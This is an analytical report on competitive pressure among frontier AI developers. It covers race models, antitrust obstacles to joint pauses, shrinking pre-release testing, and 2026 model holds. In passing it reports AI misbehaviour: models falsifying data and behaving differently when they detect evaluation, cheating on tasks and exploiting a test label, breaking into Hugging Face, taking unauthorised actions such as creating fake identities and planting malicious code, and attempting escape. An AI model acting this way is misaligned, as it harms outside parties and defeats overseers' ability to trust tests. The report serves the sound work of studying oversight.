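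This supports the weak version of the claim, since a large enough shared danger can restrain firms that care only about profit. But the firms count only their own profits, so they may race at a level of risk the public would find intolerable. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint more likely, but racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the technology can.

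Information also has a different effect when firms can respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A firm that cannot see whether its rival has sped up has less reason to hold back. Knowing a rival's strength may therefore be dangerous in a one-time race but useful to firms trying to keep an agreement to hold back.

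### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

Competitors may cut their precautions in response to one another because each fears falling behind, which is known as a race to the bottom. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they run long trials. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that in older industries, regulators, courts and customers have made carelessness expensive enough to keep safety at an acceptable level.

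AI developers face the same three pressures, but Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought they were weaker:

- **Customers** cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and waiting to see what goes wrong is dangerous if some failures are irreversible.
- **Courts** struggle with very large or widely spread harm, and may act too late if progress is very fast.
- **Regulators** need technical expertise, and in 2019 there was very little regulation aimed at AI.

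Many developers would still prefer a safer industry, but they find it hard to coordinate to create one. Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, each of which corresponds to a feature of the two-developer game.

| Factor | Change in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer is more confident that the other will be careful |
| Shared upside | Being careful together is worth more than 6 |
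| Low exposure | A careful developer whose rival rushes gets more than 2 |
| Low advantage | A lone rusher gets less than 8 |
| Shared downside | Rushing together is worth less than 3 |

If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, care is the better choice when

6p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 3(1 − p)

With the original numbers, care is never the better choice, however large p is. But if a lone rusher gets only 5, care is better whenever p is above one half. Trust can then decide the outcome, so building it is most useful once something else has reduced the reward for cheating.

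Industries have sometimes regulated their own safety. American nuclear power companies set up an institute that inspects their plants, and chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues note that people generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. Self-regulation may therefore still depend on outside pressure.

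Askell and colleagues describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. It assumes that being first is a substantial advantage, although companies that enter later can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes. It also treats companies as caring only about profit, which the researchers do not believe. They think single-round games make cooperation look harder than it is, because real companies deal with each other repeatedly.

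### Does competition law stand in the way?

Karnofsky worried that antitrust law might stop rivals from slowing down together. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including price-fixing and joint limits on output, without considering any justification.

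*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four ways developers might pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Form of pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with each other | High, because a court may treat it as a joint limit on output |
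| Each developer signs with the same outside auditor, whose findings trigger pauses by all | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
| A law requires the pause | None under antitrust law |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but would also prove that the companies had an agreement. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not protect them under antitrust law. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers may not want to test that in years of litigation.

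On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that developers coordinate their pace, and leaders of the other three companies had responded favourably. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some of the discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

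Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. In the two-developer game, a developer that is careful alone gets a payoff of 2.

A broad antitrust exemption deserves suspicion because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the authorities to explain what the law allows. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards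 that restrict competition.

Clearer guidance would be useful, because the DOJ and FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics.

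The law leaves room for other kinds of cooperation. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more together under existing law than the debate about a waiver suggests. Competition law is still a serious obstacle to a binding joint slowdown, but it gives developers little excuse for failing to test their own models properly.

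### An experiment with an artificial race

The models assume that people respond to incentives in a calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did when they played such a race for money. The researchers recruited 471 people through the website Prolific. 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338 participants.

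Participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also earned small payments:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
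| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

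People did not play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that they would.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Share of Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The 60% and 90% groups barely differed (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing how the first two behaved, played less safely than both by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played.

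The prize may help explain why the risk level mattered so little. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and get 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that player's risk of a setback is only 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99 units. When the maximum is 60%, the expected payoff is only slightly higher, at about 103.

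In the main analysis, the rival's behaviour was the best predictor of a player's next choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after a rival chose Safe. When the researchers allowed the effect to vary with the player's own last choice and position in the race, the ratio was about 1.9 for players who had just chosen Safe. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the ratio was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. People probably copied their rivals, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

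The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the analysis does not show cause and effect.

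To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which successful strategies spread. With a 10% maximum risk, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. This gives some hope that severe private danger can encourage care. However, the simulation matched the participants best when the researchers assumed that people's choices were very noisy.

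The experiment's results are more worrying because players risked only their own money. They could not push the cost of an accident onto outsiders, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. With the 10% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn slightly more than two who always chose Safe, so choosing Unsafe was not a mistake. With the higher maximums, two players who always chose Unsafe would have ended up much worse off than two who always chose Safe. Real developers can also leave other people to bear some of the harm, which gives them a further reason to take risks.

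### How seriously experts take the race

Many specialists consider competition one of the main dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. In this Delphi study, the experts saw each other's anonymous reasoning and could change their answers. They rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

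Competitive dynamics had the highest expected severity, 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. If organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts gave competitive dynamics on average a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). With practical, affordable countermeasures, the estimate fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops for any of the risks. This suggests the experts thought governments and companies could do something about competition, but Saeri and colleagues did not specify the countermeasures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

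These percentages are not reliable forecasts. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts, and they rated only the risks they knew about. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. That may be because a race causes harm through other risks on the list, such as a cyberattack that uses a model released too early.

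The experts held governments and the developers of general-purpose models most responsible for addressing the risks, and thought users and the public were most exposed to them. Saeri and colleagues concluded that voluntary action by developers would not be enough under competitive pressure.

### From games to companies

The results of these games depend largely on the payoffs, which their designers choose. If a developer that rushed alone got 5 instead of 8, and two that both rushed got 1 each instead of 3, both developers would be careful without any penalty. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a developer gains by releasing a month earlier, or how much another month of testing would reduce the risk. Both amounts probably differ from one model to the next. A developer far behind the leader may gain little by rushing, while one about to lose its largest customers may gain a lot.

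The games also reduce care to a single choice or number. A real developer can release on schedule with stronger safeguards, give a model to a few customers first, or hire more testers. If extra testers can finish the same tests sooner, being careful need not delay the release. Some customers will pay more for a model they trust, and an accident at one company may drive business to its competitors. None of the games described here includes these possibilities.

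Members of the public playing for a few pounds also differ from the people who run AI companies. Participants had two minutes for each decision and nobody to consult, whereas an executive has lawyers, safety staff, a board and a reputation built over years. Executives also have far more to gain, and some of them believe that a rival's victory would be a disaster for the world. It is hard to say whether executives would be more or less careful than the participants. AI systems are no better as substitutes for executives. When frontier models played the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), their strategies were more extreme than people's.

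There is some evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure. Huamani reports that in July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They were asking governments to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research, so they had a reason to emphasise this pressure. The statement also does not show whether any developer skipped a test or released a model early because of a rival. The time developers spend testing each model before release is more direct evidence, although a shorter test can result from either less care or better tools.

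## Testing time and safety reports under release deadlines

A developer has several kinds of work to do between finishing a frontier model's training and releasing it. They often overlap, and a tight deadline can interfere with each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that went on sale on September 3, 2026, describes all this work.

| Stage | What usually happens | What a tight deadline can do |
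|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Staff measure the model's dangerous abilities and look for bad behaviour | Staff skip slow tests or end them early |
| Outside tests | Specialist groups and government institutes run their own tests | Testers get only a few days, or an unfinished model |
| Safeguards | The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters and monitoring | Nobody has time to retest the last repairs |
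| Safety report | The developer publishes its results and describes the remaining risks | The report comes out late or leaves things out |
| Decision | Safety staff advise and executives decide | Executives have already chosen the date |

Ending a test early can change its result. To find out whether Astra could attack well-defended software by itself, OpenAI asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws in a web browser. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version.

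Executives make the final decision about a launch. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation after seeing an internal report on the safeguards, and the company's leaders then decide whether to launch. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind's safety team can recommend against a launch through its managers, but that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it.

### From six months to a few days

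OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and its competitors hurried to catch up. In February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard with an advertisement in which Bard made a mistake about a space telescope. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The same week, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot soon threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

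Bing's chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI launched under that name five weeks later. GPT-4 is now the usual example of a model that its developer spent a long time testing before release. Microsoft had adapted the model for Bing, so the chatbot's behaviour may be weak evidence about OpenAI's tests, but long testing by a model's developer does not guarantee that every product built on the model will behave well.

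OpenAI's later launches were quicker. Windows Central cites a report that OpenAI left its safety team little time to test GPT-4o in 2024 and sent invitations to the launch party before the team had run its tests. In February 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do by themselves, got access to GPT-4.5 a week before release, according to a METR page preserved on the Longterm Wiki. The version it received was an earlier checkpoint, saved before OpenAI had finished the model.

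In April 2025 the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) made it widely known that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises what eight OpenAI employees and outside testers told the newspaper. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. With o3, a new model, some had less than a week. One person testing o3 said that OpenAI had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

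The sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. A former technical employee considered it bad practice to test checkpoints and then release a different version. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models, training them further on specialised data, to test how dangerous a determined user could make them. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, it had done this only with older, less capable models.

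OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. It also said there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning tests and that it followed best practice. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Once testers have found a dangerous ability and written a test for it, they can check the next model much faster, so the two-month delay with GPT-4 does not prove that a week was too short for o3. The delay is a stronger warning about new kinds of danger, which have no tests yet and which a more capable model is most likely to bring.

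### Missing and late reports

Several safety reports fell behind in early 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe three cases:

- Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a report. It said on April 2 that one was coming, but had not published it a week later.
- OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, an AI research tool, weeks after the launch.
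- Meta published a report on Llama 4, but critics found it short and lacking in detail.

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report for every major new model more powerful than existing ones, and it made similar promises at international meetings. It told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the launch. This may well be true, since a company can test a model without publishing a report. But outsiders had no way to check, and Google did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google had labelled the release experimental, and it published a short report in mid-April, about three weeks after people began using the model.

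Meta's thin report mattered because Llama 4 has open weights, so Meta could not have withdrawn the model if readers of a fuller report had spotted a problem.

Outside experts blamed competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. Their explanation is plausible, but neither Wachter nor the other critics Nolan and Kahn quote could see how the companies had made their decisions. Publishing a report is a much smaller burden than postponing a launch, so it is worrying that, in the space of about two months, three large developers had trouble producing a full report on time.

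### How long outside testers had in 2026

OpenAI has since published its reports more promptly, perhaps partly because some laws now require them. It published the Astra report on the day of release, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on that model's release day, November 17. Between the two, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), about an update to two other models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Terra.

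A safety report published on time can still need corrections. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the report's section on the model's behaviour, adding that a lack of failures in its tests did not show the model would be reliable elsewhere. Two weeks later, it corrected Astra's scores on a medical test that it had set up wrongly.

The time given to outside testers has varied more. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, tested Astra for three days. The nonprofit SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had longer with the next flagship model. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received the model on October 26, sent OpenAI its first findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release.

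| Model | Released | Outside testing before release | Safety report on release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR had one week, with an earlier checkpoint | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Google did not say | No |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some testers had less than a week | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research had three days | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio had 18 days, including 7 with the updated versions | Yes |

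Four of the five models are OpenAI's, so the table provides little evidence on whether other developers give testers more time. It also shows no steady decline in testing time since 2025.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. But when Astra reasoned at maximum effort, it mentioned in about half of the samples that it was being evaluated, and a model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's real tendencies.

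The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran short of time with Astra and did not finish testing whether monitoring would catch the model misbehaving during long tasks. In a separate simulation, Astra attacked third-party software projects that were not part of its assignment. When OpenAI released the model, AISI was still investigating whether Astra had done this only because it had detected that the projects were not real.

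By July 2026, some testers were complaining publicly that they now got days with a model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often had to share one connection with a usage limit, which ruled out large tests. Good tests were also becoming more expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced many of these problems to voluntary access, which means testers have to stay on good terms with developers.

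Testers may also lack time to check a repair made shortly before release. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a method that gets around the model's safeguards for many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the schedule left AISI unable to test the final version properly.

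Some problems with testing would remain even if testers had more time. METR (2026) tried to estimate the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a human expert would take. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, and it based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others partly on results from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions based on its confidential information, though METR says that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions.

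### Better tools and smaller steps

OpenAI's explanation for shorter tests deserves to be taken seriously. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to running 1,000 of those chips for more than eight days. The search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. No human team could have made as many attempts in six months, so the length of a testing period is a poor measure of how much testing took place.

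But automated tests need people to check them, and this takes time. In one biology test, the model had to pick which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some early versions of the model had worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI has now retired the test.

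Developers also release models more often than they used to. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, most of the earlier test results still apply, but frequent releases do not guarantee small steps. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found mixed changes in biology and no clear jump, with a gain of about three percentage points on a virology test. The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was much larger. On one of OpenAI's hacking tests, Sol succeeded against 1 of 22 targets and Astra against 10. In AISI's tests of mathematics without written reasoning, Sol could solve problems that take a person about 4 minutes, and Astra could solve problems that take about 31.

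A model's willingness to do harm can also change even when its abilities barely do. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra for help getting dangerous DNA orders past manufacturers' checks. With OpenAI's filters outside the model switched off, it refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused them all. The complete product, with its filters on, had refused every request throughout, so ordinary users were probably in little danger. But if the filters failed, the model's own refusals would be the last protection.

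This case shows that a tester with a ready-made test can find an important fault within four days, but not how thoroughly OpenAI fixed it, since the updated version only had to pass the same test. Bergal's question about whether developers repair faults or merely patch them applies here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes a similar problem in OpenAI's own tests. The company found that its new models resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier ones, and responded by making the new models refuse more high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers this only a partial repair.

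### Are tests before release overrated?

Shah thinks that people rely too heavily on testing models just before release. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah gave three reasons:

1. Companies want to launch as soon as they can, so a rule that tests must come first encourages them to build fast tests instead of good ones.
2. Abilities improve fairly smoothly. A developer can test the previous model, or test the new one a month early, and set its warning threshold well below the point of real danger. If a model stays under the threshold, its successor should be safe to release.
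3. Tests before release do little about the harm a model could do inside the company, where staff may be using it long before outsiders get access.

The second reason depends on the safety margin being larger than any single increase in ability. The jump in hacking ability from Sol to Astra shows how large that margin may need to be. But a careful developer can anticipate some large jumps. Some time before releasing Astra, OpenAI had decided that the model might reach Critical, the highest level of danger on its scale for hacking, and had strengthened its protections.

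Shah does not apply this reasoning to a model's tendencies, because small changes in training can have large effects on them. Google DeepMind checks before every launch whether a model will, for example, help write a suicide note or encourage violence, and Shah said the company will not launch a model that does badly enough. The results from SecureBio support this exception. Safeguards also need testing before every launch, because a test of last month's filters reveals little about a filter the developer changed yesterday.

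Some testers agree with Shah on the third point. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm before any release. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models. OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass behavioural tests before staff can use it widely. METR adds that future models might behave better in tests only because they have learned to avoid detection, and that testers cannot rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

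Shah works for a company that would benefit from fewer delays before launch, so the argument calls for some caution. But Shah does not want less scrutiny, and would prefer that outside experts spend a long time inside each company, much as central banks supervise commercial banks. The first reason also supports the critics, because it holds only if launch dates limit testing. Shah said that Google DeepMind could probably do better tests if it had longer, and that staff can ask for more time, but only up to a point.

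### Telling haste from efficiency

Testing time could have fallen because developers are in a hurry, their tools have improved, or each new model differs less from the last. More than one of these explanations may be true, and what outsiders could observe would depend on which ones are.

| Observation | If developers are in a hurry | If tools are better or steps are smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Important tests unfinished at launch | Often | Rarely |
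| Testing time when a rival has just released a model | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Testing time for an unusually large step | No longer than usual | Longer than usual |
| Serious faults that appear only after months of further testing | Many | Few |

Apollo and AISI did not finish their work on Astra, which suggests that testing was rushed. But testers nearly always want more time, so the best evidence is a specific question they could not answer, such as whether monitoring would catch Astra during long tasks. The third row is weak evidence of the same thing. Apollo had three days with Astra, which was a large step, while SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which was a small step in biology. However, the two organisations test different things and may have asked for different amounts of time. It would be fairer to compare how long one tester had with each of several models.

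To check the second row, outsiders would need to know when training ended, when testers received the model, when the developer last changed the safeguards and when executives chose the launch date. Developers could publish these dates without revealing how they built the model. It would also help to know how often developers moved a launch date because a test was unfinished.

For the last row, someone could keep testing a model for six months after its release and record when each serious fault was found. AISI has done something close to this. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reported that both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, which was the institute's hardest hacking test. The report came out almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release, but OpenAI had already given that model its highest danger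 rating for hacking, and AISI had switched the safeguards off. The result therefore confirmed a known danger rather than exposing one that the earlier tests had missed.

Deadlines cannot explain every limit on outside testers. A developer could let them use a model more heavily without delaying the launch. If it does not, it is probably saving computing power for other uses or treating their tests as a low priority.

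## When developers have held models back

Testing protects the public only if a bad result can change what the developer does next. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models, or stopped training them, more than once for safety reasons. How each hold ended suggests how much safety the developer considered enough.

OpenAI had withheld a model before, in 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for the time, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little, because it was not selling GPT-2. Critics accused it of exaggerating the danger, and in August two young researchers announced that they had reproduced the full model for about $50,000. But OpenAI could not recall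 the weights once it had published them, so releasing the smaller versions first was a sensible way to find out whether the danger was real.

The models of 2026 could do far more damage than earlier ones, and developers gave up more by holding them back. The list below covers the main cases but leaves out OpenAI's early limits on GPT-5.6, which the government had requested.

| What the developer held back | Reason | Who went without | How long | What ended the hold |
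|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Hacking ability | Everyone except cyber-defence partners | About four months, from February to June | Stronger safeguards against misuse |
| Training of OpenAI's latest models | The Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's own researchers | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Stricter isolation and monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking ability that might be Critical | Customers, and some of OpenAI's researchers | 27 days, from August 7 to September 3 | New safeguards |
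| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Customers | Cancelled | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it seven weeks later |
| New Anthropic models | Filters against misuse were too weak | Most customers | Still in place on November 30 | |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | A higher safety standard | Anthropic's own researchers | At least six weeks, until January | |

### Four months with Mythos

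Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. It limited access to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had better safeguards and released the models generally. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later listed the delay among nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

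Amodei was answering a critic and had an incentive to make the sacrifice sound large. Outsiders know when the models went on sale but have to take Anthropic's word for when they were ready. A company can also have other reasons to launch slowly, such as a shortage of computing power. Still, the hold gave defenders a valuable head start. The ability to find flaws in software is as useful for repairing it as for attacking it, and for four months only the people doing repairs had this ability. Such a head start is temporary, and by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws.

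In June, Amodei warned that serious risks from models acting on their own might not be far behind the risks of hacking. The warning soon looked apt. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while testing their hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Claude Mythos 5.

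Anthropic responded by pausing the training of unreleased models for several weeks. It found that Mythos 5 had kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after meeting evidence that it was connected to the real internet, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person, and it cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. The safeguards that ended the four-month hold were designed to stop criminals from misusing the model, not to handle a model that exceeds its instructions during testing.

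### The Hugging Face breach and the August pauses

OpenAI's worst known incident of this kind happened in July 2026. While the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models went beyond the exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI asked Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to help investigate. Nolan reports that Redwood attributed the behaviour to the pursuit of a high test score and found no sign of a longer-term scheme, which is reassuring about the models' aims but does not make the break-in any less serious for Hugging Face.

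OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

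A second problem came up while this was going on. OpenAI had not used Astra, an unreleased model, in the test that led to the breach. But on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help.
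- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for models rated Critical, whether or not the company plans to release them. OpenAI therefore paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

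More tests removed most of the doubt. Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating and said the model's safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

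OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. That extra computing continues after the pause, and a company that did not care about the result would have little reason to accept it.

How much OpenAI gave up by delaying Astra is harder to judge. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI's first announcement, but OpenAI had not published a launch date, so the release may have slipped by much less than 27 days. OpenAI used the time mainly to work on safeguards and secure its own research systems. The time apparently did not go to outside testers, since Apollo Research had three days with Astra and AISI could not finish its work.

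### Who could use GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in stages. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) describe the plan.

| Group | What it could use | When |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme | Astra | From September 3 |
| Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers | Astra | Within days |
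| A small group of trusted testers | Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | At first, this group only |
| Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders | Advanced abilities for defensive work | After the testers |

OpenAI gave businesses GPT-6 Astra first so that they could deal with weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). They had only a few days, which is very little time for that, while Anthropic's partners had four months with Mythos. The comparison is slightly unfair because ordinary customers still did not get Astra's full hacking abilities, but release stages only days apart leave almost no time for problems to surface before the next stage.

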